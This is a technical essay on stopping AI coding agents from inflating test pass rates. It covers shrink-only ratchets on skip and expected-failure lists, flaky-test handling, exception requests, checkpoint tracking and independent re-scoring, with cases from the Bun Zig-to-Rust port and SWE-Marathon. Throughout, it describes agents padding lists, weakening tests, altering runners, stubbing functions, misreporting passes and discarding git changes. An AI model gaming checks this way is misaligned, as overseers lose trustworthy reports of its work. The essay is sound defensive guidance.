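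A project could also store the exact error message with each entry, as WebKit does, but I would not make merges depend on the message staying the same. A test with five assertions (individual checks) stops at the first one that fails. If an agent fixes that assertion and a later one fails, the message changes even though the code has improved. A rule that rejected new messages would block that improvement. The messages are more useful as a record for people to read.

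### Ratchets in existing tools

Several tools already implement part of this rule, and the table compares what they are designed to do. The AI company Imbue describes ratchet tests in its instructions to its coding agents. These tests count unwanted patterns in source code, such as "to do" comments.

| Tool | What an entry records | If a listed problem disappears | How the list can grow |
|---|---|---|---|
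| Model Context Protocol | A scenario or a single check | The run fails | Somebody edits the file |
| pytest, strict xfail | One marked test | The run fails | Somebody adds a marker |
| ESLint | The number of violations of a rule in a file | The run fails, unless an option prevents it | `--suppress-all` |
| PHPStan | An error message, a file and a count | PHPStan reports it, unless a setting prevents it | `--generate-baseline` |
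| Imbue's ratchet tests | The number of matches for a pattern in a project | The test still passes | `--inline-snapshot=fix` |

By default, pytest doesn't fail the run when an xfail test passes, and Ganssle thinks most people won't notice a few such passes among thousands of tests. With `strict=True`, such a pass fails the run until somebody removes the marker. Ganssle compares this to a ratchet, because a repaired test stays repaired as long as nobody puts the marker back. Most human teams don't put it back, but pytest doesn't prevent it, and an agent can usually edit the test files that contain the markers.

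ESLint stores a count of accepted violations for each rule in each file. If a file had two accepted violations of a rule and now has five, ESLint reports all five, because the count doesn't show which are new (ESLint, *Introducing bulk suppressions*, 2025). A run also fails when the suppressions file contains entries that no longer apply (ESLint, *Bulk Suppressions*). Some users found this too strict, so ESLint added an option that lets such runs pass (ESLint, 2025). An agent that can change the command can also use that option.

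PHPStan's handling of counts is a particular risk with agents. The tool reports an error when a problem occurs more or fewer times than the baseline records. When a count has gone from one to three, PHPStan's *Error Identifier* recommends changing the number in the baseline to three, or removing it so that PHPStan ignores every occurrence. An agent that follows this advice makes the baseline more permissive. The agent can also regenerate the whole file with one command, as PHPStan's *The Baseline* describes.

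Automatically removing entries is much safer than automatically regenerating the list. PHPStan's `--fix` option removes entries that no longer match anything, and KotlinIsland's variant of the Python type checker mypy deletes the baseline file once all the errors in it are gone. A merge check can let an agent run such commands freely because they only shorten the list.

Imbue wrote its ratchet tests with agents in mind. Each test counts the matches for a pattern and fails if the count exceeds a stored number, called a snapshot. *Writing Ratchet Tests*, which SkillsMP republishes, tells agents to fix the code if a test fails and never to run the command that would raise the snapshot. Each failure comes with an explanation of why the pattern is bad and what to write instead, which is worth copying in any merge check.

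As a defence against padding, though, these tests have two weaknesses besides their use of a count. The snapshot is in the repository, so the ban on raising it works only if the agent obeys it. And if the agent reduces the matches from ten to seven without lowering the snapshot, it can later add three new ones without failing the test. *Adding new lint rules without the fuss* notes this second weakness in an ESLint option that sets a maximum number of warnings.

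### Checking at every commit or only at merges

A large refactoring (reorganising code without changing its intended behaviour) often breaks tests for a while. An agent that replaces the way a JavaScript engine stores text might break 4,000 tests in the morning and have them all passing again by the evening. If every commit had to pass the full check, the agent couldn't commit its work in between. It would have to build the new version alongside the old one and switch over at the end, or avoid the refactoring.

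Frequent checks also use a lot of machine time. If the suite takes 20 minutes and the agent makes 300 commits, running it after every commit takes 100 hours. Checking only at merges avoids most of that and lets the agent break tests on its own branch between merges.

The disadvantage is that errors are found later. After two days and 300 commits, it may be hard to find the commit that broke a test, and the agent may have built a lot on top of it. A reasonable compromise is to split the check. The subset comparisons need no test run, so they can block every commit that makes a list grow. The full suite can run on the branch every few hours to inform the agent, but it only has to pass at the merge. During a refactoring, the agent then leaves the lists unchanged, even while its branch has unexpected failures.

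The rule must always compare the list with the baseline on the main branch, not with the previous commit. Otherwise, an agent that fixed t3 and removed its entry could not restore the entry if t3 broke again, even though t3 had never passed in any accepted version.

When several agents work on a project, two branches can each pass the check and still break a test once merged, for instance if one agent renames a function that the other has started to use. The check should therefore test the code as it will be after the merge, and handle one merge at a time.

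### Which of the eight moves the rule stops

| | Move | Does the rule stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adding tests to the skip list | Yes |
| 2 | Adding tests to the expected-failure list | Yes |
| 3 | Widening an entry | Yes, if the check expands entries into individual tests |
| 4 | Deleting tests or narrowing which ones the runner finds | Only if the check takes its list of tests from the pinned suite |
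| 5 | Weakening a test or its expected output | Only if the check uses its own copy of the tests |
| 6 | Changing the runner or its reporting | Only if the check uses its own copy of the runner |
| 7 | Starting with an inflated list | Yes for expected failures, which are stale at the first comparison; for skips, only if the first measurement used empty lists |
| 8 | Writing code fitted to the known tests | No |

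If a project applies the shrink-only rule to results from the agent's own copy of the runner, the rule reliably protects only against edits to the lists. It may even make other ways of hiding failures more tempting, because an agent that can't add a difficult test to a list still has to deal with it.

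## Letting justified entries in: suite updates, flaky tests and exceptions

A rule that expected-failure lists can only shrink also rejects some legitimate work. A new version of the suite may bring new failures, a flaky test may happen to fail, or a correct change may break a test that used to pass. If the rule can't handle these cases, whoever runs the agent will probably switch it off. Each case needs its own procedure, narrow enough that an agent can't use it to list ordinary failures.

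### Updating the suite

Suppose the upstream maintainers publish a version with 400 extra tests, and 150 of them fail on the current code. None of the 150 is in the baseline, so the check rejects the update even though the code is no worse.

For a run of a few days, the simplest answer is to keep the old version until the run ends. A project that can't wait should make the update a separate change, which moves the version pin and the expected-failure list but contains no product code:

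1. Take the last accepted version of the code and leave it alone.
2. Run both the old and the new suite on it, with the trusted runner.
3. Compare the files of the two suites to find the tests that are new (set `A`) and those that upstream has altered (set `M`).
4. Add the failures among these tests to the list, and delete entries for tests that no longer exist.
5. Have a person approve the change, then store the result as the new baseline.

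The check replaces the condition `F_new ⊆ F_old` with `F_new − F_old ⊆ A ∪ M`, so every entry added to the expected-failure list must belong to a test that was added (`A`) or modified (`M`) upstream. The skip list still may not grow.

| Test in the new version | Result on the unchanged code | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| New | Fails | List it |
| Altered, passed before | Fails | List it, after a person has read what upstream changed |
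| Unaltered, passed before | Fails | Reject the update and find the cause |
| Renamed | Same as before | Move any existing entry to the new name |

The third row covers faults in the update itself. If neither the code nor the test has changed, a new failure must come from the runner, the machine or a flaky test. If upstream edited a helper file that thousands of tests load, those tests also count as changed.

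This comparison works only if the change leaves out product code. If the same change also rewrote the date functions, nobody could tell whether a failing date test came from the new suite or the rewrite. The agent also shouldn't choose the suite version. The pinned version should move only forward, to one upstream has published, because an older version or a private copy might lack tests that are hard for the agent.

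A suite update can change the pass rate even though the code stays the same. In the earlier example, 35,000 of 50,000 tests passed. With 400 more tests and 250 more passes, the fixed-denominator pass rate falls from 70% to 69.9% (35,250 of 50,400). A larger update could move it by several points, so a project should publish results for both suite versions on the day it switches.

Chromium's developers often import tests from a suite that browser makers share. *Web platform tests*, Chromium's guide to this process, recommends keeping new tests and marking the failures as expected, but reverting the import if a huge number fail. It also warns that an import can record wrong expected results for flaky tests. A new test that fails half the time may pass in the one run that sets the baseline, stay off the list and then block the next merge. Running each of the 400 new tests five times takes only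 2,000 test executions and finds most such tests.

### Flaky tests that fail by chance

Rare chance failures add up in a large suite. Suppose each of 50,000 tests fails by chance once in 100,000 runs. The chance that a run has no false failures is (1 − 1/100,000)^50,000, or about 61%, so about 39% of runs have at least one. A check that runs ten times a day would reject about four good merges a day. An agent that trusts such a rejection may spend hours looking for a bug that doesn't exist.

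One retry nearly removes the problem. A test now has to fail twice in a row, which happens once in 10 billion attempts, or in about one suite run in 200,000. This assumes the two failures are independent, but an overloaded machine can make the same test time out twice, so the retry should run later or on another machine.

Retries also hide unreliable code. If a timing bug in an agent's code makes a test pass only 30% of the time, allowing up to three tries raises the chance of a pass to 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

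To avoid this, the check can require five passes in a row after an unexpected failure, instead of one. The test that fails once in 100,000 runs will almost always pass all five. For the test that passes 30% of the time, the total chance of acceptance is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3⁵, still about 30%. This adds little running time because the check can stop at the first failed retry, so a test that always fails needs only one more run.

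The remaining 30% comes from a lucky pass on the first try. The next merge will probably expose the bug and be wrongly blamed for it. When a test fails unexpectedly, the check should therefore also run it on the last accepted code, perhaps 20 times. A test that fails 30% of the time will almost certainly fail at least once in 20 runs, but one that fails 1% of the time has only an 18% chance of doing so. Twenty clean runs on the old code are therefore good evidence that the test isn't badly unreliable, but it could still fail occasionally.

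### Listed tests that pass by chance

A shrink-only rule causes more trouble when a listed test passes by chance. Suppose the test passes 20% of the time. After one such pass, the strict rule treats its entry as stale and removes it. The test then has an 80% chance of failing and blocking the next merge, and the agent can't put the entry back.

If a test passes 20% of the time, requiring five passes in a row before removing its entry cuts the chance of removal at each merge from 20% to 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. Over 100 merges, that chance rises to about 3%, whereas under the single-pass rule the test has an 89% chance of losing its entry within ten merges. Five passes are too few for a test that usually works, because one that passes 80% of the time will pass five times in a row in about a third of attempts. For a test with mixed results in its history, requiring 20 passes in a row would be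 safer and would reduce that chance to about 1%.

This relaxes the earlier condition that the list must match the failures of a single run. An entry can now stay if its test failed at least once in the repeated runs. But the ratchet no longer protects unreliable tests. A listed test's pass rate can fall from 80% to 10%, and only a record of the individual results would show the decline.

That record exists only if the tests keep running. Comments in Chromium's main expectations file tell developers to list flaky tests as flaky rather than skip them, so that the machines still run them and developers can collect data and update the entries. The version-control system Mercurial has its own ratchet script, *contrib/python3-ratchet.py*, which Fackler added in 2017. In March 2018, Bullock stopped it from advancing on two particular releases of Python. A test that passes on one release may fail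 on another, so a project should pin the supporting software along with the suite.

### Accidental passes and the Tahoe-LAFS ticket

Some deterministic tests pass by accident. Tahoe-LAFS, a distributed file-storage system, had this problem in 2020 during its port from Python 2 to Python 3. As a ratchet, its developers kept a file of the tests that should pass on Python 3, the reverse of an expected-failure list, and added each newly passing test to the file.

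In *Allow the ratchet job to pass if tests pass which are not*, the developer exarkun (2020) reported that the job had failed while he was porting a module of file utilities, because some unrelated tests had started to pass. He had to add them to the list, which made the change confusing to review, since nobody had ported the code they tested. He worried that they "may also flap back to failing" and disrupt someone else's work. He proposed that the job tolerate unlisted passes, and accepted that people would then no longer be forced to list the tests they had ported.

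His colleague chadwhitacre (2020) went further in *Ratchet based on test module, not individual test*. He argued that if such a test failed again, a developer could remove it from the list by hand, which was annoying, or fix it, which was "a rabbit hole". He thought tolerating unlisted passes wouldn't help enough, because developers would still have to tell intended passes from accidental ones. The team closed exarkun's ticket without adopting its proposal. From 14 August 2020, the automated checks on Python 3 ran only the test modules on a manually maintained list, and nothing ratcheted automatically.

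That was sensible for a team porting one module at a time, but it would suit an agent less well. Much of the burden came from editing the list by hand, which a merge check can do automatically. With a hand-kept list of modules, an agent could also break any test in a module that nobody had declared finished.

Many tests for a programming language check that the engine rejects invalid code. An engine that can't parse a feature rejects every use of it, so it passes the tests for invalid uses. When an agent adds the feature, those tests fail until it also writes the rules about what is invalid. Usually the agent should write the rules in the same merge. If there are dozens of rules and other work depends on the feature, it is reasonable to let the tests fail for a while, which requires an exception to the shrink-only rule.

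### What an exception is for

A project that starts with a full baseline needs few exceptions, because any test that has never passed is already on the expected-failure list, whether the test is faulty, the feature is out of scope or the agent couldn't work it out. Only a test that passed at the last accepted merge and now fails needs an exception. Besides accidental passes, legitimate reasons include correcting faulty code that had passed a faulty test, and removing a feature the project has decided to drop.

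The request should name one test and give facts that somebody else can check. An invented example:

```
test:      language/fields/invalid-name.js
reason:    passed only because the parser rejected all fields
evidence:  valid-name.js failed before this change, passes now
issue:     #412, "reject invalid field names"
requested: agent, commit 7c1e0a
approved:  (a person, from their own account)
expires:   14 days after approval, or when #412 closes
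```

While it waits, the agent can leave the change on its branch and work on something else. This also gives the agent an honest alternative of the kind that reduced cheating in the ImpossibleBench experiments.

The approval must come from a person, through an account that the agent can't use. Approval lost some of its independence in the repository of CleverAgents, an automation platform made by the company CleverThis, where bots review many of the changes. *fix(test): remove lingering @tdd_expected_fail tags for closed bugs #797 and #1028* (freemo, 2026) proposed removing some expected-failure tags, and several reviews described as independent came from the same account that proposed the change. The reviews still had some value, since early comments from that account pointed out that the first version had deleted only the text about the tags and left the tags in place.

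The last review was weaker. The end-to-end run had passed on the previous version, which still had the tags on four end-to-end tests, and failed on the version that removed them. The reviewing bot blamed an existing problem on the main branch, whose latest run it described as "cancelled/failing", and the change was merged. The bot may have been right, but a cancelled run doesn't rule out the four untagged tests as the cause.

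### How a reason goes out of date

CleverAgents has stricter written rules than most projects. CleverThis requires every expected-failure tag to include a bug report number. The tag works like pytest's strict xfail, so the run fails if a tagged test passes. Whoever fixes the bug must remove the tag. Preferably, different developers write the test and the fix.

Some tags still stayed in place after their bugs were fixed. In April 2026, CleverThis' *feat(tests): replace all @skip tags with proper @tdd_expected_fail tags or remove them* (2026) replaced or removed 234 skip tags in 82 files, which had kept those tests out of every automated run. When the tests ran again, 84 passed because somebody had already fixed the bugs. In June, HAL9000's *chore(tests): remove stale tdd_expected_fail tags from tests now passing on master* (2026) removed expected-fail tags from 22 more tests, whose 11 bugs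 had also been fixed.

Tying an entry to its issue automatically would help, but the two can disagree in both directions. All the examples below come from CleverAgents.

| Issue | Test | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Passes | The 11 bugs from June | Remove the entry |
| Closed | Still fails | #1080, #2609, #3046 and #4227 | Reopen the issue or open a narrower one |
| Open | Passes | #4271 and #4281 | Remove the entry and leave the issue open |
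| Open | Fails | Any bug nobody has fixed | Keep the entry until its expiry date |

The four closed issues in the second row had fixes on the main branch, but these dealt with other aspects of the bugs. Deleting an entry as soon as its issue closes would therefore make the suite fail, and keeping it would leave a failure that nobody is working on. Closing an issue should trigger a new run of the test and a new decision about the entry.

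*feat(ci): implement TDD bug tag quality gate for bug fix PRs*, by CoreRasurae, adds a check that blocks a change from closing a bug while the bug's expected-failure tag remains. The check finds the bug's number by searching the change's description for phrases such as "Closes #123", so it would miss a fix made in passing or an issue that somebody closes by hand.

A fixed expiry date covers those gaps. The check should stop accepting an exception once it expires, blocking the next merge until there is a repair or a renewal. This can stop an unattended run over a weekend, so the date should fall on a working day, with a warning beforehand. Two weeks is long enough for most repairs in an agent's run. A renewal should require fresh evidence.

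### Checking a plausible justification

The change that replaced the 234 skip tags also gives good and bad examples of checking a reason. According to its first description, some expected-failure tags were kept because bugs #1080 and #3046 were still open. A review bot repeated the claim and approved of the tags. A second reviewer, posting from the author's own account, looked up the bugs in the issue tracker and found that both had been closed before the change was proposed. That reviewer guessed that the fixes hadn't yet reached the main branch, but according to the corrected description, they had.

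Both mistakes were plausible sentences about facts that anyone could look up. A reviewer should turn each reason into a test of its own:

| The agent's claim | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The upstream test is wrong | Read the standard, and run the test on other established implementations |
| The test is flaky | Repeat it on the old and the new code |
| The failure existed before | Run the test on the last accepted code |
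| The feature is out of scope | Look in the scope that people agreed before the run |
| The bug is still open | Look in the issue tracker, then run the test |

Running the test on other implementations is especially useful with a public suite. An agent needs a very good argument to call a test faulty if three mature JavaScript engines pass it. The claim is worth taking seriously if all three fail, though they may just lack a new feature. A script can do most of these checks before a person reviews the entry. The reviewer should also look at the results before reading the agent's explanation, because a fluent explanation makes it easy to stop checking.

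### When exceptions become routine

Exceptions weaken the ratchet's guarantee by a known amount, because the number of passing tests can fall only by as many as the approved exceptions cover. Twenty single-test exceptions a day for ten days would allow a loss of 200 tests, which would lower the pass rate of a 50,000-test suite by 0.4 percentage points. Even so small a loss may include some of the most important tests.

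Chromium's expectations files show how entries accumulate when adding them is easy. One file labels a group of entries "a mass dump of all the current WPT failures", which nobody had yet sorted through. The first entry in the group accepts both a pass and a failure, so no result can show that it is stale. Xia's change *Add test expectations to unblock wpt-importer* gives no reason beyond its title, and an account named Rubber Stamper approved it. In *How to get notified when WPT auto-roller disables a test?*, a developer was told to sign up for automatic bug reports.

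This approach makes sense for Chromium because the importer has to keep running and the developers responsible for a feature can come back to its failures later. An agent told to raise the pass rate has no such reason to return. If a one-line request reliably gets a test excused, asking is easier than fixing the failure, and the agent can in effect still edit the list itself.

A project might cap the number of open exceptions at ten, each for one test, so that an eleventh has to wait until somebody resolves an earlier one. The right number depends on the suite and on how many requests a person can check properly in a day. If the cap is too low, an agent that can't get a justified exception may write special code to satisfy a faulty test. It also helps to record the rate of requests, because a sudden rise may mean that the agent has run out of tests it can fix.

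## Tracking how the lists change during a run

A ratchet compares two versions of the lists at each merge and keeps no history. Anyone judging a multi-day run also needs to know how the project reached its final score, particularly if the project has no ratchet or has granted many exceptions. Regular checkpoints provide that history.

### What to record at each checkpoint

A separate process should take the checkpoints on a machine the agent can't write to. At each checkpoint, it fetches the agent's latest commit, runs the test suite and stores the results where the agent can't access them.

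| What to record | Where it comes from | What it helps to find |
|---|---|---|
| Tests found | The runner, compared with the pinned suite | Deleted tests, or a runner that finds fewer |
| Tests passed, failed and skipped | The result of each test, by name | Repairs and regressions |
| Failures on the expected-failure list | The results and the list together | Failures that the runner counts as passes |
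| Entries added to each list | Version control | Padding |
| Entries removed from each list | Version control | Repairs, and moves from one list to the other |
| Changes to test and runner files | Version control | Weakened tests and altered scoring |
| Both pass rates | The counts above | A growing gap between them |

A test run that ends early can show no failures even though some tests never ran. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) charts test runs from May 2026, when agents ported the JavaScript runtime Bun from Zig to Rust. Some of those runs had no failures but ended early because a newer version replaced them. Bun's own test runner can also cut a run short, with a `--bail` option that saves machine time by stopping after a set number of failures. A checkpoint should therefore store the number of tests that actually ran.

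Version control records how the lists change, but agents can damage that record. About two minutes into the main part of the Bun port, agents began running git commands that set aside or discarded changes in a copy of the code they all shared. *Lessons learned* (michaellady, 2026), an analysis prepared with AI agents, points out that the port's thousands of commits became a single commit on the main branch when it was finished. The checkpoint process should therefore copy every commit to a place where the agent can't rewrite it.

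Another analysis of the port, *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, counts 6,755 commits, with a median of nine seconds between them. No large test suite can run that often, so, as with the ratchet, the process can compare the lists at every commit and run the suite less often, perhaps once an hour.

### Why net change misleads

Suppose an agent removes 300 entries from the expected-failure list and adds 280 between two checkpoints, so the list shrinks from 1,500 entries to 1,480. From the totals alone, it would look as if the agent had repaired 20 tests.

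What this means depends on the 280. If they were already failing but nobody had listed them, the agent has gained 300 passes. If they all passed an hour ago, it has gained only 20 and broken 280 things that used to work. The net change is the same in both cases, so the record has to keep additions and removals apart:

- added = `L_new − L_old`, the tests on the new list but not the old one
- removed = `L_old − L_new`, the tests on the old list but not the new one

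As in the ratchet, these sets should contain individual tests, with every wildcard expanded. Comparing the lists at every commit also finds entries that exist only briefly. An agent could add 200 entries after one hourly checkpoint, report a green run and delete them before the next, and the hourly copies of the list would show no change.

### A 30-hour run on 10,000 tests

In this invented run, the agent uses only the skip list, and the expected-failure list stays empty.

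| Hour | Passed | Skipped | Failed | Reported pass rate | Fixed-denominator pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6,000 | 500 | 3,500 | 63.2% | 60% |
| 20 | 6,800 | 1,800 | 1,400 | 82.9% | 68% |
| 30 | 6,900 | 2,900 | 200 | 97.2% | 69% |

Over the last ten hours, the reported rate rose by 14.3 points, while the fixed-denominator rate rose by 1 point. If the skip list had stayed at 1,800, the extra 100 passes would have raised the reported rate only to 84.1% (6,900 of 8,200), so the other 13 points came from added skips.

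The problem started earlier, though, between hours 10 and 20. The agent added 1,300 skips in that period, more than it did later, but it also gained 800 passes, so the period looks productive. Failures fell by 2,100, and the gain in passes was equal to 38% of that drop. In the last ten hours, failures fell by 1,200 and passes rose by only 100, or 8% of the drop, probably because the agent had run out of tests it could fix.

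Different changes can produce even these same totals. The simplest reading of the last ten hours is that the agent repaired 100 tests and skipped 1,100 failing ones, but it could also have repaired 400, skipped 800 failing ones and skipped another 300 that used to pass. Only the results for each named test can show which happened.

### When to raise an alarm

Some changes justify an alarm however small they are. Somebody should look whenever an upstream test file or the runner changes, the number of tests found changes without a suite update, or a test that used to pass appears on a list.

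An alarm for list growth needs a threshold, since even an honest agent will skip a few tests, but an hourly threshold can miss slow growth. In the example, the gap between the two pass rates grows from 3.2 points to 28.2 by hour 30. If the agent works at a steady pace within each ten-hour stretch, the gap widens by about 0.9 to 1.5 points an hour, so an alarm set to sound above 2 points an hour would never sound.

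Comparing with the last checkpoint a person reviewed works better. If someone reviewed the checkpoint at hour 10, the same 2-point limit triggers an alert at hour 13.

The gap can also widen in an honest run. With the skip list fixed at 500 tests, a rise from 6,000 to 9,000 passes widens it from 3.2 to 4.7 points. A limit on the number of tests added to the list since the last review avoids that false alarm. The limit could be the number a person can check properly in one sitting, perhaps 50. In the example, the agent adds 130 tests an hour once hour 10 has passed, so it would trigger this alarm within half an hour. In a project with a ratchet, the limit should be zero, apart from approved exceptions.

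### Reading a sample of the additions

Nobody will investigate 1,100 new skips one at a time. The stored results help decide where to start, because they include each test's result from before the agent added the test to the list.

| Earlier result | Likely explanation | How many to read |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | The agent broke it, or the test is flaky | All |
| Failed | The agent gave up, or the test is faulty or out of scope | A random sample |
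| Crashed or timed out | The test may have been holding up the rest of the suite | A random sample |
| None | The test is new | All, if there are few |

A random sample of 60 is enough for a useful estimate. If 5% of the additions were unjustified, the chance of seeing none of them in 60 would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. So if all 60 are justified, probably no more than about 55 of the 1,100 are unjustified. A sample can still miss the unjustified skip that matters most, so it's worth reading all the tests that used to pass.

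The checkpoint process, not the agent, should draw the sample, and it should sample tests rather than lines of the file. If one wildcard line accounts for 900 of the 1,100 skips, a sample of lines would probably miss it. Each sampled test then gets the same checks as an exception request.

### What to do when an alarm sounds

The operator should stop merges and save the agent's logs. The agent can usually keep working on its branch unless the runner has changed, because its test results may then be false. Comparing the lists at each commit shows which commits added the entries. The operator can then run the affected tests with empty lists, on the code just before and just after those commits, to see which tests the agent broke.

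An operator can usually undo the padding without discarding code. In the example, restoring the skip list from hour 20 and keeping the code from hour 30 would lower the reported rate from 97.2% to 84.1% and leave the fixed-denominator rate at 69%. Anyone who has relied on the higher figure needs to know about the correction, including any agent that decides whether the work is finished.

Changing whatever led the agent to pad the list can also help. When Sumner told the agents in the Bun port to get the code to compile, they replaced functions that had errors with stubs (empty stand-ins), which reduce the error count much as skips reduce the failure count. They also wrote long comments defending such workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem was gone within a few hours. In the ImpossibleBench experiments, however,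 stricter prompts helped much less on the larger tasks. If the padding comes back after a new instruction, the project needs a ratchet.

### The Bun port and its test files

The Bun port is a useful case because outsiders asked whether the agents had fixed the code or the tests. Sumner ran about 64 copies of Anthropic's model Claude at a time to translate 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust. Nearly all the figures are his own, and he isn't a neutral observer, because he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

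Bun's tests are in TypeScript, so the same suite could test both versions. The port first ran on the project's automated test machines around 8 May. Two days later, failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Everything passed on Linux after another day and a half. Sumner merged the port on 14 May, with all six platforms passing.

A fall that steep isn't evidence of padding, because one bug can make hundreds of files fail when a program has only just started to run. But the number of failing files doesn't show how many tests fail in each one, or whether agents repaired the tests or skipped them. Sumner says he checked by hand before merging that the tests were running and not being skipped.

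His final counts are 60,624 tests on Linux, 58,850 on macOS and 57,337 on Windows, presumably because some tests apply to only one system. He doesn't give the same counts for the Zig version, so readers can't confirm that no tests disappeared. He also counts about 1.39 million assertions on Linux. The assertion count is worth recording at every checkpoint, because if it falls while the number of tests stays the same, somebody may have weakened a test.

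Test counts are comparable only if the same program made them. Андрій-Ка searched the source files and reported 18,610 tests in *Analysis of changes in the Bun codebase after the rewrite from Zig to Rust*, less than a third of Sumner's Linux figure. He expected a search to miss several thousand, because it can't find tests that exist only when the suite runs.

In May, a commenter on the discussion site Hacker News, xiphias2, wrote that the port was getting failing tests to pass by changing the tests. Sumner replied "False" and gave an audit of the test files:

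| What the port did to the tests | Sumner's count |
|---|---|
| Test files deleted | 0 |
| Existing tests skipped, marked as to-do or stripped of assertions | 0 |
| New tests added as skip or to-do | 5 |
| Test files changed | 28 |
| Lines added | 1,312 |
| Lines removed | 141 |

The five new tests record unfixed bugs in the port that no test had covered before. Most of the added lines are also new tests.

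The audit also mentions a change to tests that give a parser extremely nested input to check that it reports an error instead of crashing. The Rust version needs less memory for each level, so on Windows it could handle the original 25,000 levels and the expected error never came. The port raised the depth to 200,000. The trade site Techzine reported critics' complaint that the port had modified tests so that the Rust version would pass. That is literally true of these tests, but they still serve their purpose, and I can't think of a better fix.

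Another commenter objected to a short pause that had appeared in one test. Two others found signs that the pause had been in the original test, and that the port had removed it and then put it back. A reviewer who saw only the last commit could easily have taken the change for cheating.

xiphias2 welcomed Sumner's answer but wished that the test changes had been in a separate pull request. That seems right. A person can read 1,453 changed lines in an afternoon, but in this case they were part of a change of about a million lines, and one commenter couldn't even get GitHub to display it.

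Sumner's audit compares the tests before the run with the tests after it, so it can be correct and still miss changes that agents made and then undid during the run. michaellady's analysis lists commits from the last 48 hours that reverted some test changes, adjusted the nesting tests and re-enabled disabled tests. These commits may be proper cleanup before the merge. The analysis has needed at least one correction, so its list justifies checking the commits but doesn't prove anything. A checkpoint record would show how long each test was off.

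### What the critics say about the suite itself

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, raises a different objection in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026). Sumner left Zig because of a long series of crashes and memory leaks that Bun's tests had failed to prevent. Kelley asks why anyone should trust the same tests to catch the bugs in a million lines of new, unreviewed code.

The claim that the code was "unreviewed" is open to dispute. Sumner says that two more copies of Claude reviewed every line and that he read a lot of the code himself, though michaellady found no approving review by a human. Kelley has a good point about the test suite. Sumner would presumably reply that Rust's compiler rejects many memory bugs whether or not a test covers them, but this doesn't help with other kinds of mistake. Sumner lists 19 known regressions from the port, all since fixed, and the suite had evidently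 passed with them in place. One was a placeholder value that cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the lower limit.

*Opinion on Bun's RIIR* mentions an issue, opened the day after the merge, reporting that the code failed a check by Miri, a tool that finds undefined behaviour in Rust programs. Андрій-Ка thinks a rewrite needs many more tests than ordinary development because so much changes at once. He calculates that Bun went from one test per 33 lines of code to one per 44, though his own totals give 31 rather than 33 for the Zig version. In *I've Given Up on Bun*, Hulk in Public objects to the development process rather than to either language.

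The port has defenders too. AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) praises the procedure, from the trial on three files to the reviewing agents. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely is also impressed, but says the method needs an extremely robust test suite. Bun's developers have since enlarged theirs. Bun 1.4, which Willison (2026) describes as the first stable version since the rewrite, came out in August. According to Bun's release notes, 1,517 more tests from the suite of Node.js, the program Bun is meant to replace, now run on every commit.

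Even a perfect checkpoint record would not have answered Kelley's objection, because it can show that the agents didn't change the tests but not that the tests were good enough.

### Which of the eight moves tracking catches

| | Move | Does tracking catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adding tests to the skip list | Yes |
| 2 | Adding tests to the expected-failure list | Yes |
| 3 | Widening an entry | Yes, if the record expands entries into individual tests |
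| 4 | Deleting tests or narrowing which ones the runner finds | Yes, because fewer tests are found or run |
| 5 | Weakening a test or its expected output | It shows that the file changed, and a person has to judge the change |
| 6 | Changing the runner or its reporting | The same, but only for files under version control |
| 7 | Starting with an inflated list | Not as growth, though breaking the extra tests later lowers the fixed-denominator rate |
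| 8 | Writing code fitted to the known tests | No, because both pass rates rise |

Move 6 can also make the rest of the record inaccurate. If the checkpoint process uses the project's own runner and an agent has changed how that runner counts passes, both pass rates are wrong from that commit on.

A ratchet rejects a longer list before it reaches the main branch, while tracking detects the growth afterwards and only helps if somebody responds. If nobody reads an alarm on a Friday evening, the agent may keep building on a list with unjustified additions all weekend. But tracking never delays legitimate work and needs no procedure for exceptions, so it is easier to add to a run already under way. If a project uses both, an unapproved addition on the main branch means the ratchet isn't working.

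## Re-running the untouched upstream suite outside the agent's control

Merge checks and checkpoint records can both give a wrong score if the program that counts passes has a bug or an agent has changed it. Re-scoring avoids this by counting passes with the upstream runner, outside the agent's control.

Re-running the upstream suite independently is worth doing even if nobody suspects cheating. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 20 software tasks with time limits of 2 to 10 hours, describes an agent that was extending an interpreter for WebAssembly, a code format that browsers run. The agent ran its own test loop, saw "34212 passed, failed=0" and submitted its work. The official check rejected it. The official suite includes invalid programs that an interpreter must refuse, and the agent's loop had silently accepted them. The totals also didn't match, since the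 official suite has 31,767 cases.

### The procedure

1. Download the suite and its runner from the upstream project, at the version recorded before the run began, and check the hash.
2. Build the agent's code from a named commit in a fresh environment.
3. Run every test, without any lists or filters from the project.
4. Store each test's result by name, where neither the agent nor its code can write.
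5. Publish the fixed-denominator pass rate, with the versions of everything involved.

*Testing Adapters* gives a workflow for people who connect hosting platforms to the web framework Next.js. The workflow fetches the adapter and the upstream suite side by side. By default it takes the suite from the development branch, so an evaluator should enter a full Git commit ID instead. Git calculates that ID from the contents, so it works as a hash.

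A suite update can greatly change the number of passes. In October 2025, the Ladybird browser gained 111,431 passes on the web platform tests, which browser makers share. Ladybird (2025) attributes most of the gain to the suite itself, which had grown by 100,751 subtests (separate checks within a test file), mainly for a new version of WebAssembly. At least 10,680 of the new passes must have come from elsewhere. The gain also took Ladybird past 90% for the first time, a level Apple uses as one of its criteria for allowing other browser engines on iOS.

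The second step sometimes fails outright. When Cursor announced its agent-built browser, the project's automated checks were failing and it had no build instructions, so an evaluator who tried it that day would have had nothing to score. Willison got a working window a few days later, after Cursor added the instructions.

The fresh environment should also lack other implementations of the same standard, because software can pass the tests by calling one of them. In their C compiler task, Desai and colleagues let agents use the existing compiler gcc to assemble and link programs, but they check that the submission isn't just a wrapper around it. For a decompression task, they remove the ordinary decoder from the machine before scoring.

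### Counting every test

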